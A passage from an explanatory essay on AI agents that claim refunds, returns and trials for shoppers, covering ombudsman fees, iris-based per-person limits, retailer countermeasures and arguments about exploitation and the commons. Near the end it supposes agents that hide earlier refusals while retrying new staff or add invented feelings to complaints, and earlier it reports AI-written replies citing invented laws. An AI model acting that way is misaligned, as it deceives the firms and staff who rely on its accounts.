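The success rates for 2025/26 cover only the first nine months. Only 43 representatives paid the fee, and another 443 stayed within the free allowance. The ombudsman has since stopped charging the fee upfront, except to the largest firms. Since April 2026, a representative has paid £80 for a case its client wins and £260 for one the client loses, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

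The fee clearly discouraged bulk complaints, and those that remained were better. It is harder to tell whether it also shut out people with good cases. The ombudsman concludes that the evidence does not suggest people lost access to justice, partly because more of them complained directly. But represented cases fell by about 78,000, while other cases rose by only 22,000. Even if all of those extra cases would otherwise have come through a representative, they account for less than 30% of the drop.

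Some of those consumers would have won. Multiplying the case numbers by the success rates gives about 76,000 wins before the fee and 56,000 after it. These estimates are rough because the rates cover resolved cases, and many of the later cases are still open. The fee also may not explain the whole fall. Complaints about irresponsible credit card lending dropped from 49,400 to 8,800, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, and the earlier surge in these complaints may have been ending anyway.

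Representatives told the ombudsman that they had dropped lower-value cases, as expected from the arithmetic. They also said that some vulnerable people would not complain without help. The ombudsman points out that it recorded 52,900 vulnerable customers in 2025/26, up from 32,000, but it had just trained more than 2,000 staff to recognise vulnerability, so better recording could account for much of the rise. In its response to the *Financial Ombudsman Service (FOS) Annual Plans and Budget 2026/27 Consultation*, Which? asked the ombudsman to keep monitoring the effect on vulnerable people.

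The ombudsman designed the fee for businesses run by people, and AI poses a different problem. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (2026), Marc Harris, the service's chief operating officer, wrote that up to a third of a small sample of replies to the ombudsman's initial assessments seemed to be AI-written or heavily AI-assisted. This suggests more work on each case, though it doesn't measure the share of complaints that AI produced.

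Some of the replies were clearer than their senders might have managed alone, and Harris thinks AI can help people with language difficulties or neurodevelopmental conditions. Others contained invented laws that staff had to check. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) also told a review of AI in financial services that heavy AI use had made some parties more entrenched and more likely to ask for a final decision. Professional representatives used AI too, sometimes sending about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages.

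A consumer who asks a chatbot to write her reply still pays nothing, so the fee does little about the AI-written material that individuals send. The total number of complaints is likely to rise again. The service received 110,500 from April to September 2026, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026). It expects 273,100 in 2027/28, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026). That is about 24% more than it would receive in a year at the April to September rate. AI may contribute to the increase, but the service also began taking complaints about "buy now, pay later" loans in July.

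A retailer could copy the ombudsman by charging companies that file refund claims in bulk and letting individuals claim for free. This would have suited the dispute with Paribus and Earny, but it would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose agent that writes from its user's own account.

### One allowance per person

A per-person limit caps how often one person may use an offer, however many accounts or agents they have. To enforce it, a firm has to know when two agents belong to the same person. World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, released a toolkit called AgentKit for this purpose in March 2026. World checks that someone is a unique human mainly by photographing their irises with a device called the Orb. That person can then register their agents in a directory, AgentBook, which links each agent's digital wallet to an anonymous number for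 that person.

Exa, which sells web search to AI agents, uses AgentKit for a free trial. When an agent asks for a search without an account, Exa replies with a request for payment and a digital challenge. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet, and Exa looks up the wallet in AgentBook to find the ID number of the human behind it. If that person has free requests left, the search goes ahead. Otherwise the agent must pay in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Each person gets 100 free searches and 100 free page retrievals a month, shared among all their agents.

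Under this system, the Stripe user with more than 86,000 accounts would get the same allowance as everyone else. A per-person limit stops evasion, but agents could still use every free request each person gets. If they do, Exa has to set an allowance that it can afford to give in full. People could also sell allowances they don't need. A student who never uses Exa could sell her 100 monthly searches to a reseller if she were willing to register the reseller's agent as her own.

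This protection requires people to enrol with biometric data. If someone's iris data leaks, she cannot replace her irises as she would a password. In 2024, regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered World to stop collecting such data. The anonymous number hides a user's name, but firms that consult the same directory could use the number to combine their records of her claims.

Exa reduces the harm of exclusion by letting unregistered agents pay. A shop that required an iris scan for every free return would shut out people who object to scanning, live far from an Orb or have no smartphone. Customers who don't use agents would also have to enrol, even though they did not cause the problem. Limits per card or delivery address exclude fewer people but are easier to evade.

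### Easier returns for trusted customers

A shop can decide how generous to be with each customer instead of applying one policy to all. The Retail Equation, an American company, scores returns for retail chains and recommends accepting the return, warning the customer or refusing. Best Buy was using it in 2018, when customers complained publicly about refusals. Riskified recommends a similar approach.

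Even an accurate score can flag more honest customers than abusers. Suppose 200 of a shop's 10,000 customers abuse its returns policy. A score that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 3% of everyone else picks out 180 abusers and 294 honest customers. Refusing returns from everyone flagged would be unfair to most of them. A warning with a reason and a chance to reply would cost the shop little by comparison, and it would let the woman with the sizing problem explain her returns.

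A customer whose agent returns everything she doesn't want before the deadline is expensive for the shop, even if every claim is truthful. If the score counts cost, she will score worse, and easy returns will go to people who have rarely used them. This may be the best available outcome for unassisted customers, who keep a policy that the shop might otherwise have ended. New customers, though, have no history to qualify them for easy returns.

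A firm could also use scores to find people who are unlikely to contest a refusal. Hoffman reports a concern that health insurers can use past claims data to identify patients unlikely to appeal. A shop could similarly give goodwill refunds to customers who would persist and refuse those who would accept a first refusal. Customers with agents would then do better than equally deserving customers without them, which is the opposite of what a fair score should achieve.

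### Keeping agents out

Some marketplaces try to exclude agents. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has banned "buy-for-me" agents and other bots that place orders without human review, unless eBay allows them. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent could shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself, and Perplexity argued that the agent should have the same access as its user. A federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and Perplexity appealed.

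Both examples concern shopping, but a marketplace that can shut agents out of accounts can also stop them filing for refunds, though it can't easily stop them giving advice. A customer can forward her receipts to a chatbot, learn that a price has dropped and paste the chatbot's message into the shop's form. In Huang and Xiao's simulation, assistants that could only advise worked almost as well as those that could act. Real people would follow advice less reliably, but banning agents from accounts would probably still restore only part of the effort that claiming used to take.

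A ban on agents most hurts people who cannot easily complete the last step of a claim themselves, such as a blind shopper using a badly designed website. A marketplace may offer its own agent instead, but it has little reason to make that agent search for refunds.

### Vaguer grounds, stricter procedures

Hoffman expects firms to rewrite their contracts as well. They might spell everything out, to leave no ambiguity for an AI to exploit. Or they might write more vaguely, because a language model can challenge a clear exclusion using only the text, while a phrase such as "reasonable wear and tear" depends on facts that the firm may know better. He predicts a mixture, with vaguer grounds for refusing a claim and stricter procedures for making one.

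For example, a firm might now promise to refund the difference if the same item gets cheaper within 30 days. It could change the terms to offer a refund "where we reasonably consider it appropriate", provided the customer applies within seven days of the price drop, uses the right form and attaches the original receipt. An agent can meet all three requirements, but an unassisted customer may miss the deadline. The firm may still use the vague wording to refuse either of them.

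Hoffman thinks AI will probably help consumers most with following procedures, and that procedures are also what firms are tightening fastest. If so, tighter procedures hurt customers without AI more than the AI-assisted customers they are aimed at. He also expects firms to raise prices to cover the cost of handling AI-assisted disputes, and to settle with some assisted claimants while stonewalling others. He calls the result a "perverse cross-subsidy".

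This is a forecast, and much of Hoffman's evidence comes from insurance and housing disputes, where more money is at stake than in a $12 refund. A shop also has to attract customers, and a refund at the shop's discretion reassures them less than a clear promise. A reader of Hoffman's article also objected that every extra term gives an AI one more thing to argue about. The ombudsman offers a partial parallel, as its next reforms include a new registration stage and powers to dismiss certain cases, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS reveals next phase of reforms* (2026).

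### Ending the offer and cutting the price

A firm can avoid all of this by dropping the offer and charging everyone less. The size of the price cut depends on how much the offer was costing. At 4% take-up, the invented shop spends $7,200 a year on refunds, so ending them would pay for a price cut of only 7 cents an item.

If half of the shop's customers have agents, refunds cost $84,600, or about 85 cents an item. Customers with agents get back an average of $1.62 per item, and the others get about 7 cents. Replacing the refunds with an 85-cent price cut would leave customers with agents about 77 cents worse off per item and the others about 77 cents better off. If everyone had an agent, the average customer would neither gain nor lose from the change. But the shop might keep some of the saving, particularly if it had been losing money on the promise.

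Shoppers may also dislike the change even when it saves them money. In 2012 the American department store JCPenney replaced most of its coupons and sales with lower everyday prices. Its revenue fell by about a quarter that year, and it soon brought discounts back. It was also changing its shops and brands, so pricing was not the only possible cause. Many customers may have enjoyed getting a bargain, or used the size of the discount to judge whether a price was good. An agent that compares final prices would ignore the discount itself, which could make plain low prices easier to sell than they were in 2012.

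The swap works better for codes and price-drop refunds than for returns, because a small price cut is poor compensation for a coat that doesn't fit. A clothes shop could charge for returns but keep exchanges for another size free. People who are hard to fit would keep some of their insurance, while those who order five coats to keep one would pay to send back the other four.

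## Does automated claiming take unfair advantage of the firm?

A shop that stops offering refunds because too many people claimed them has lost something it valued, but its customers haven't necessarily treated it unfairly. A shop also loses money when customers switch to a cheaper rival, and nobody thinks those customers have wronged it. To have a fair complaint, the shop must show that claimants took something they weren't entitled to.

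Philosophers discuss this kind of complaint as exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), co-written by Alan Wertheimer, defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. The exploiter uses another person's vulnerability for his own benefit. Using a vulnerability this way isn't always wrong, since a chess player may exploit a weakness in her opponent's defence, so the definition depends on what makes an advantage unfair.

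### Can a customer exploit a company?

Most discussions of exploitation treat the company as the exploiter, as when a sweatshop pays low wages. But a company's losses fall on its owners, staff or other customers, and someone who returns a box of stones in place of a laptop clearly wrongs them, even though the company itself has no feelings to hurt and usually has more money and better lawyers than the customer. A firm with a lenient policy is also vulnerable because it can't check most claims, so it relies on people being honest and on most of them not claiming.

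Whether a claim leaves the firm worse off depends on what we compare it with. Suppose an item costs the invented shop $40 and sells for $60. After a $12 refund, the shop still makes $8, which is less than it would have made without the claim but more than if the customer had never come. A customer who returns a coat, however, leaves the clothes shop $15 worse off than if she had never come.

Neither comparison shows whether the claim was fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off buying the water than going without, but the seller still exploits her because she pays more than she would in a fair deal. Similarly, the refund takes unfair advantage of the shop only if the shop would have kept the $12 in a fair deal.

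An equal split of the gains from trade is one idea of a fair deal, but it is a poor test of exploitation. If the customer values the $60 item at $80, the sale creates $40 of value and each side gets $20. After the refund, the customer gets $32 and the shop $8, which looks lopsided. But by the same test, the hiker took advantage of the seller, because she gained her life and he gained only $1,000. The test would also make the fairness of a refund depend on how much each customer wanted the item.

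An older idea is that the fair price is the market price, which the encyclopedia traces to Aquinas and Locke. Locke thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town near famine, provided the buyers could afford it. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100. The anchor seller singles out one person and charges him more because he is desperate. A customer who claims a published refund does nothing like this, because she gets what the shop offered to everyone who bought the item.

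### The firm wrote the offer

The case that automated claiming is fair has five premises:

1. The firm wrote the offer, and the customer had no say in the wording.
2. The firm knew what its terms allowed.
3. It could have limited them, for instance with a cap or a minimum claim.
4. It can end the offer for future purchases.
5. The customer tells the truth in every claim.

If all five hold, the firm bet on how many people would claim. A customer who claims may contribute to the firm losing that bet, but she has not deceived it or forced it into anything.

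The second premise used to be the weakest. A bank that wrote a price protection benefit before 2015 knew its wording but could hardly have foreseen an app that searched people's inboxes for receipts. That excuse becomes less plausible each year. Capital One's current benefit allows four claims a year, so at least one bank now writes terms that can withstand frequent claiming. A large retailer that publishes an unlimited refund promise today has had ample warning that customers may use software to claim.

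The fourth premise is stronger than it looks, because a firm can often stop dealing with one customer without ending the offer for everyone. *Commercial & Litigation* (2016), a newsletter from the law firm Luther, describes how German courts treat people who return so much that postage exceeds the profit on their orders. In 2004 a Hamburg court held that a retailer may in principle refuse further orders from them. In a 2013 survey of 350 German online shops, two-thirds said they excluded such customers. In 2016 a Cologne court struck down one retailer's clause on closing accounts, but only because closing an account also cut the customer off from e-books and audiobooks they had already paid for.

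### Firms also profit when people forget

A second argument for claimants is that the rules should apply equally to both sides. Firms keep the money when customers miss a deadline, and they usually see nothing wrong with that. The cruise passenger who regretted buying her $25,000 ring got no refund because she was too late. If the jeweller may enforce the 30-day deadline against her, another customer may use an agent to return a ring on day 29.

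This argument about consistency works well against a firm that strictly enforces its own terms. A stronger version holds that firms have taken so much from inattentive customers that agents are only taking some of it back. Supporters of this version can point to Amazon. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, alleged that Amazon had enrolled tens of millions of people in Prime, its paid membership scheme, without their knowledge or consent and had made it difficult to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Neither the company nor the two executives the FTC also sued admitted guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

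Hassle affected the refunds too. AARP's *Millions of Customers Will Soon Receive up to $200* explains that the first payments, of up to $51, went out automatically to people who had hardly used their membership. A second group had to file claims, and that process closed in July 2026. By September, Amazon had paid a little over $845 million, or about 56% of the refund money. A revised order then raised the maximum to $200, extended eligibility to people who had used up to 20 Prime benefits in a year, and made the remaining payments automatic. The FTC tells customers they don't have to file a claim or complete any forms, which is work an agent also saves its user.

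The settlement is good evidence that firms can make a lot of money from hassle and that regulators will sometimes stop them, but it is weaker support for taking the money back. The FTC's case was about people who had never knowingly agreed to subscribe or who had tried to cancel and failed, not people who signed up willingly and forgot to cancel. Their complaint was also against Amazon in particular, so it gave them no claim on a streaming service that sends clear reminders before each trial ends.

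Rory Van Loo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a more careful case for balance in *Consumer Agents* (2026). He observes that American lawmakers in the 1930s strengthened unions and stockbrokers, which helped workers and investors, but did nothing similar for consumers. Consumer law has mostly regulated how sellers treat buyers. Van Loo wants it also to support third parties that act for buyers, as it already does when it requires card issuers to investigate disputed charges. Software makes this practical for small sums, because nobody would hire a person to save a few dollars on groceries. He complains that businesses have long used lawsuits and technical barriers to keep such tools out.

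If a union can bargain hard for its members without exploiting their employer, a shopper isn't exploiting a shop merely by using an agent. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, by the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, says that agents can avoid the biases that mislead human shoppers. But it warns that agents controlled by dominant retail platforms may favour those platforms, so the balance may not shift towards consumers as far as Van Loo hopes.

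Van Loo's examples mostly concern people who would otherwise pay too much, for instance because fees appear late in the checkout. His argument clearly applies to cancelling an unwanted subscription, but it applies less well to starting ten free trials without intending to pay for any. He would also hold some agents to a duty of loyalty to their users, but that doesn't settle what those users owe the firm.

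### Was effort part of the price?

Firms can reply that the five premises leave out a condition everyone understood. In practice, the shop offered $12 to anyone willing to spend half an hour claiming it, and the agent's user collects the $12 without spending that time.

The legal scholar Harry Surden made a general argument of this kind in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). He argued that costs can protect interests that no rule mentions. Following a person everywhere used to be so expensive that hardly anyone did it, so most people had some privacy even where no law guaranteed it. Technology that makes surveillance cheap removes that protection while the law stays the same. Surden wanted lawmakers to identify interests protected only by cost, and to ask whether those interests needed a rule once the cost fell.

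The hassle of claiming protected lenient policies in the same way. An agent removes that protection without breaking any of their terms, which is why firms can sincerely feel that customers have changed the deal.

The shop may still not have deserved the protection. Privacy matters to people whether or not a law mentions it, but a furniture shop has a much weaker claim to the extra profit it makes when customers misjudge the effort of pasting a code. Firms can also supply the missing rule themselves. A bank can put a limit in its next benefits guide, while a person whose movements have become easy to track needs help from a legislature. Surden's argument therefore gives firms a reason to ask for time to adjust, particularly if they made long-term promises before agents existed, but little reason to expect low take-up forever.

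Firms also never required customers to do the work of claiming themselves. A shop accepts a parcel that the customer's husband brought to the post office, and a bank accepts a form that a customer's secretary filled in. Nobody called this cheating, although it also did no damage, because few people could afford a secretary to claim a $12 refund.

Lawmakers have often treated the effort required of consumers as an obstacle to remove. Under the Prime settlement, members must be able to cancel by the same method they used to sign up, and the process can't be difficult, costly or time-consuming, AARP reports. *Praxisleitfaden zur Umsetzung des Widerrufsbuttons* (2026), a guide for online businesses from the German industry association Bitkom, explains that an EU directive has changed the rules on distance contracts so that customers can cancel a purchase with a button. These rules concern subscriptions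 and legal rights, and a shop that offers a voluntary refund may still ask for a form. But they make it hard to argue that consumers generally owe firms their time.

### Purpose and wording

An offer has a purpose as well as a wording. A price-drop refund is meant to persuade people to buy today instead of waiting for a sale, so a customer who buys today and later collects the difference has done what the shop wanted. Likewise, a shopper who returns trousers that don't fit is using free returns as intended, even if her AI agent books the courier immediately.

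A free trial is meant for people who might subscribe. Someone who has already decided not to pay knowingly gives the firm no chance to persuade him, but he takes little that the firm can fairly claim. A trial is a form of advertising, and people who accept a free sample of cheese don't have to consider buying any. The complaint against him is more serious when the trial is expensive to provide. A trial that costs a streaming service $1 is a normal marketing expense. But if each trial costs an AI company $25, someone who has his agent start trials across the market, with no interest in any of the products, imposes a real cost on firms that get nothing from him.

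Sometimes a policy's wording includes its purpose. If a mattress company promises a refund to anyone who "isn't sleeping well", a customer who sleeps well but has found a cheaper mattress can't truthfully claim it. An agent that looks only for the deadline and the refund address could easily miss that condition. If the company instead takes mattresses back for any reason, the customer's motive doesn't matter under the terms.

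### The mattress ruling

In 2016, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), decided a very similar case. EU law lets people who buy online withdraw from the contract within a set period without giving a reason. exali's *BGH* sets out the facts. In early 2014, a customer ordered two mattresses from an online shop that advertised a low-price guarantee. Before the withdrawal period ended, he found them cheaper elsewhere. He asked the shop for the difference and said he would otherwise withdraw. The shop refused, so he sent the mattresses back. It then refused to return his money, arguing that he was abusing his right of withdrawal to enforce the price guarantee.

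The customer had compared prices and offered to keep the mattresses if he was paid the price difference. He won in every court. The Federal Court of Justice held that a withdrawal is valid if the customer declares it in time, and that his reasons are in principle irrelevant. The judges saw his conduct as a result of the competition that the right of withdrawal creates, which a consumer may use to his advantage.

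They allowed an exception under which, according to exali, a customer could lose the right if he was deliberately trying to harm or harass the seller. Global Law Experts' *BGH* describes the exception as limited to rare cases in which the firm is particularly vulnerable. This is close to the philosophers' idea of exploitation, since it depends on the firm's vulnerability and not only its loss.

The man did by hand what an agent could do with every order, and the court saw nothing wrong with it. But the law required the seller to grant the right the man used, so the ruling doesn't show how courts would treat an offer that a firm makes freely. An earlier case, about an online auction, is closer to that situation. The same court (Bundesgerichtshof, 2014) rejected the seller's complaint that the buyer was abusing his rights. It said that a bidder need not offer the presumed market value, because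 the chance of a bargain is part of an auction's appeal. Judges may find abuse only in exceptional cases, after examining all the circumstances.

German law also takes account of purpose, but it charges for use instead of blocking the return. In October 2016 the same court considered a customer who bought a catalytic converter online, fitted it to his car, drove with it and then withdrew from the purchase. bevh (2016), the German online retail association, welcomed the ruling that such a buyer may have to compensate the seller for the damage. Removing packaging is less serious, and in its *Urteil vom 3. Juli 2019* (2019) the Bundesgerichtshof let a customer withdraw from buying a mattress after he had taken off its protective film. The same distinction would suit the dress worn to one party, because the shop's fair complaint is about the wear and a deduction from the refund would meet it.

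Courts may become less generous as agents spread. Busch (2025), in *Consumer Law for AI Agents*, points out that consumer law assumes a human being makes the decisions. The law favours consumers partly because they are the weaker party, and a buyer whose software checks every price and deadline is not as weak as the man with the mattresses. A court could therefore read the exception more broadly. That would be hard to justify for the right of withdrawal, because a buyer with an excellent agent still can't try a mattress before it arrives.

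### A potter with a returns policy

The balance argument is weakest when the firm has done nothing to deserve the claims. Suppose a potter sells mugs from her own website. She makes $10 on each mug and offers free returns because the big shops do. A customer's agent orders six mugs in slightly different blues, and the customer keeps one. If postage costs the potter $8 each way, the five returned mugs cost her $80. After the $10 she makes on the sixth, she loses $70 on the order, though she had no part in whatever Amazon did to its Prime members.

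The five premises are also weaker in her case. She wrote the offer and can end it, but she may have copied the wording from another site without working out what it allowed. She has no analysts to forecast take-up and not enough sales to absorb a bad month. A large clothes retailer has both, and it expects people to order several sizes.

A customer can act within their rights and still take unfair advantage of a firm. E-commerce Germany News' *The most important court decisions for online retailers in 2025* (2026) describes a tradesman who renovated a customer's bathroom after agreeing the job by phone and email. The customer accepted the work without complaint, didn't pay, and then said he had withdrawn from the contract. The tradesman had never told him about the right of withdrawal, so the court sided with the customer. The case involved a legal right rather than a lenient policy, but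 few people would think it fair that a small business got nothing for its work because of a paperwork mistake.

An agent with permission to claim everything may not distinguish the potter from a department store, and its user may never learn who she is. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can exploit another person by mistake. But the user chose the instruction, and if he tells an agent to take whatever any seller allows, he can foresee that some sellers won't be able to afford it.

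Small firms have no general exemption from automated claims. If a mug arrives cracked, the potter owes a refund, and an agent does nothing wrong by asking for it. But she has a fair complaint when a customer uses her generosity for a trivial benefit and would see, if he checked, that the cost to her was out of proportion.

### Asking for favours

Most of the case for claimants doesn't apply to goodwill refunds. The firm usually hasn't written an offer, so it has no terms to know or limit. It can refuse any request, but it decides based on what the customer tells it. The fairness of the request therefore depends on whether the firm gets an accurate picture.

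An accurate complaint can still mislead a firm. Suppose an agent complains to a delivery company whenever its user's food arrives less than hot. That happens six times a month, and the company gives her $5 each time. The company pays because it thinks she was upset enough to write, when she enjoyed all six dinners and has forgotten about them. If the agent adds that she was "deeply disappointed", it is lying.

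Repeated appeals can mislead in a similar way. An agent refused by chat may try again by email an hour later, and then by phone. If it doesn't mention the earlier refusals, the third employee believes she is the first to hear the complaint. She may grant a refund she would have refused if she had known that two colleagues had already looked at the case.

Something like this may have happened when Paribus emailed Amazon from customers' own addresses to ask for goodwill refunds. The price had fallen, but an employee reading the email could reasonably have assumed that the customer had noticed the drop and minded enough to write, when the customer might not have known about it.

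Firms can't object too strongly to scripted complaints, since their own staff often read apologies from a script. A frank request for a favour isn't unfair just because software wrote it. If the agent identifies itself and mentions any earlier refusal, the firm knows the relevant facts and is free to say no. Once a firm assumes that agents write most complaints, a polished letter no longer misleads it about the customer's feelings, though an agent that hid earlier refusals would still mislead it.

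### What shoppers think is acceptable

In *Consumer Ethics* (1992), the marketing researchers James Muncy and Scott Vitell asked Americans how wrong they found various things consumers do, and sorted the answers into four groups. People were harshest about actively benefiting from something illegal, such as drinking a can of soda in a shop without paying. They were less harsh about benefiting passively, such as by keeping quiet after getting too much change, and less harsh again about questionable but legal conduct, such as lying while haggling over a car. They were most tolerant of behaviour that seemed to harm nobody, such as returning something after trying it and not liking it. Researchers have since used the scale in many countries and generally found a similar order.

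Judging by this research, most people would probably accept a truthful claim for a price-drop refund, because it is legal, it deceives nobody, and any harm to a large shop is hard to see. In Riskified's survey, more people accepted ordering several sizes than returning something they had worn. A shop's terms can allow both, so people seem to care about how the customer used the goods as well as whether the rules allow it.

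Neither study covered an agent that claims everything automatically. People might judge delegated claims more leniently because the user does so little herself, or less leniently because the harm is easier to see when thousands of people claim at once. A survey could test this by describing the same refund claimed once by hand, once by an agent, and on every purchase by an agent. It would also need to vary the firm's size. People may excuse a claim against a large company partly because they can't see who bears the loss, which would be a reason to doubt their judgement about fairness.

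### Which claims are fair

Automated claiming is easiest to defend for price-drop refunds and price matches with published terms. The firm chose the terms, the customer uses them for their purpose, and she states only facts that the firm can check. The one serious objection is that the firm counted on the effort of claiming to limit claims, and a large firm can deal with that by changing the offer. The same is true of discount codes that are open to anyone. The balance argument also supports using these codes, because a shop that advertises a discount while expecting nearly half its buyers to miss it has little reason to complain if those buyers use it.

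Cancelling a trial on time is fair, even if the firm expected to earn money from people who forgot. Taking a trial with no intention of paying is harder to defend. It imposes little on the firm when the trial costs almost nothing to provide, but it comes closer to taking unfair advantage as that cost rises and the user's interest in the product falls.

Whether a return is fair depends on what the customer did with the goods and who sold them. Sending back what doesn't fit is fair at any shop that invites it. A customer who has used something should expect to pay for the wear, even if the terms let him avoid it. Ordering far more than he could plausibly keep is acceptable from a chain that has planned for it, but not from the potter.

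A request for a goodwill refund is fair if the complaint is real and the firm would make the same decision if it knew who wrote the message and how often they had asked. An agent fails this test if it sends accurate complaints about things its user never minded, or if it keeps trying new employees until one gives in.

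## Does automated claiming damage something customers share?

A claim can be fair to the firm and still leave other customers worse off. If enough people let agents collect every price-drop refund, the shop may stop offering them, and a customer who used to claim by hand gets nothing. Similarly, villagers who each catch a few more fish can together empty the lake they share. How well the comparison works depends on what customers share.

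### How far a generous policy resembles a commons

A commons is a resource that is hard to keep people out of and where one person's use leaves less for others, such as a lake that anyone may fish. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied these resources in *Reformulating the Commons*.

The invented shop's refund promise doesn't fit that description well. The shop can close accounts, cap claims or change the terms for future purchases. One customer's refund also doesn't directly reduce the next customer's, because the shop pays its 3,000th claimant the same $12 as its first. Other customers lose only if the shop responds by cutting the offer. Its managers can restore the offer later, whereas a collapsed fish population may never recover.

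A closer comparison is a private lake whose owner sells day tickets. If the fish run out, the visitors took too many, but the owner also set no limit on the catch.

The promise resembles a commons more closely in how people use it. The shop can keep the promise going until claims reach a certain number, but no customer knows how near that number is. Customers are strangers who never discuss how much to claim. Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* describes laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous people overused a shared resource. Letting them talk reduced the overuse and left them better off as a group. Outside the laboratory, large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world challenge the assumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users.

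A shop's customers can't copy the irrigators, because they have no way to meet and no power over the terms. The shop has to manage the promise for them. It has a good reason to do this while few customers claim, because the promise then earns it money.

Customers may also share firms' willingness to take a stranger's word, which extends beyond any one policy. This willingness is much closer to a commons than a refund promise is. A delivery company refunds a cold dinner without proof because most people who complain are telling the truth, and no firm owns this general honesty. A firm that knows nothing about a new customer has to judge her by how other people have behaved, so every liar makes it slightly harder for her to be believed.

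Truthful claims don't damage this trust in the same way. A shop that checks 10,000 claims from agents and finds all of them accurate has more reason to believe the next one. Honest automated claiming instead undermines the firm's expectation that few people will claim. With a price-drop refund, the shop can check the price, so it can keep trusting claims even when many more arrive. That is harder with a goodwill refund, because the effort of complaining was part of the firm's evidence that something had really gone wrong. An agent that truthfully reports every lukewarm dinner can therefore make a firm doubt all complaints.

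### What if everyone felt free to claim?

People often object to overuse by asking "What if everyone did that?" Philosophers call this reasoning universalisation, and it features in Kant's ethics among others. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether ordinary people reason this way. They point out that the question can't be taken literally, because society would collapse if everyone became a dentist. A better question is what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and this does no harm because most people don't want to.

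Their main experiment was about 20 people on holiday at a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people used it, nothing bad would happen, but if more than seven did, the fish would be gone by the end of the summer. One of the group, John, wants to use the hook. He has asked the other 19 and knows that none of them will use it.

About 600 people judged whether John may use a new fishing hook. Some read that the other people fishing had enough fish and enjoyed a leisurely pace, and 76% of these participants thought it acceptable for John to use the hook. Others read that everyone wanted to use the hook but had decided against it out of concern for the fish. Only 44% of this group thought it acceptable, although John's fishing would do no harm in either story.

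In a follow-up, John's neighbours were all interested in the hook but personally committed to traditional fishing. John's use of it was acceptable to 93% of participants when the lake could never run out of fish, and to 51% when it could. The neighbours behaved identically in both versions, so participants picking up on a local norm against the hook doesn't by itself explain the gap.

Participants cared about more than whether John's plan would defeat itself. In another version, he ran tour boats and wanted to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if everybody used it. He would lose nothing if the fish died, but participants were still less willing to accept his use of the oil when many others wanted to use it too.

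The experiments show that universalisation is common, but they don't show that most people use it. Levine and colleagues estimate from differences between conditions that about a third of participants used it. In a later experiment, they showed each new participant several versions of the story. Of these participants, 55% always accepted John's action, 18% always rejected it, and 27% changed their answers broadly as universalisation predicts. The researchers excluded many participants for failing questions about the story, including 394 of the 1,000 in the main experiment.

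The invented shop's promise stops paying for itself at 3,333 claims a year. Before agents, a refund claim passed the test because customers made only 600 claims, even though everyone already felt free to claim. A claim fails the test once every customer has an agent, because customers who feel equally free to claim then make 13,500 claims.

Strangely, this also makes it wrong for a woman who has claimed by hand for years to continue, even though her conduct hasn't changed. She could reply that her principle is "claim when you happen to notice a price drop", which would still produce about 600 claims if everyone followed it. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how people decide which principle a single act expresses. John's principle could be that everybody may use the hook, or that everybody named John may. The wording of the principle matters a great deal for refunds,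 because "claim what the shop offers" and "have software claim everything the shop offers" can describe the same $12 payment.

A deeper problem is that the test compares a world in which everyone interested acts with one in which nobody does. If nobody uses the new hook, people on the lake still catch fish the old way. But if nobody claims a refund, the promise gives customers only false reassurance, and they get no more in refunds than if the shop had ended it. Customers get the most from the promise when some of them claim and most don't, but they can't all benefit equally from that arrangement.

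### Are the other customers holding back?

Another complaint against heavy claimants is that they let others carry the burden. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, traces the idea to H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Rawls's fuller version, from 1964, requires that the scheme be just, benefit everyone involved and depend on nearly everyone cooperating. Anyone who accepts its benefits must then do their part, even if the scheme would survive without them.

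Robert Nozick objected that giving people things they never asked for doesn't oblige them to give something back. He imagined a neighbourhood in which 364 other adults take turns running a public address system, playing records and telling stories. You sometimes open your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes, and Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up a day to it, because you never agreed to the scheme and may not think it worth the trouble.

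Simmons replies that receiving a benefit is different from accepting one. In his example, a man called Jones angrily refuses to join his neighbours' plan to dig a well. Once they have dug and paid for it, he goes there every night and takes water that nobody will miss. Jones never agreed to anything, but he went out of his way to get the benefit, so he owes a share of the work.

A customer whose agent requests a refund is more like Jones than like someone who overhears a broadcast, so Nozick's objection does little to excuse her. But she may still owe other customers nothing, because Jones's neighbours dug a well and it is unclear whether the other customers have done anything comparable.

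Another of Simmons's examples shows what is missing. A community protects its water pressure by banning lawn watering in the evening, although half the members could water their lawns without affecting it. He thinks it would still be unfair for one member to do so, because that member would be taking advantage of others who are deliberately holding back and following the rule in good faith.

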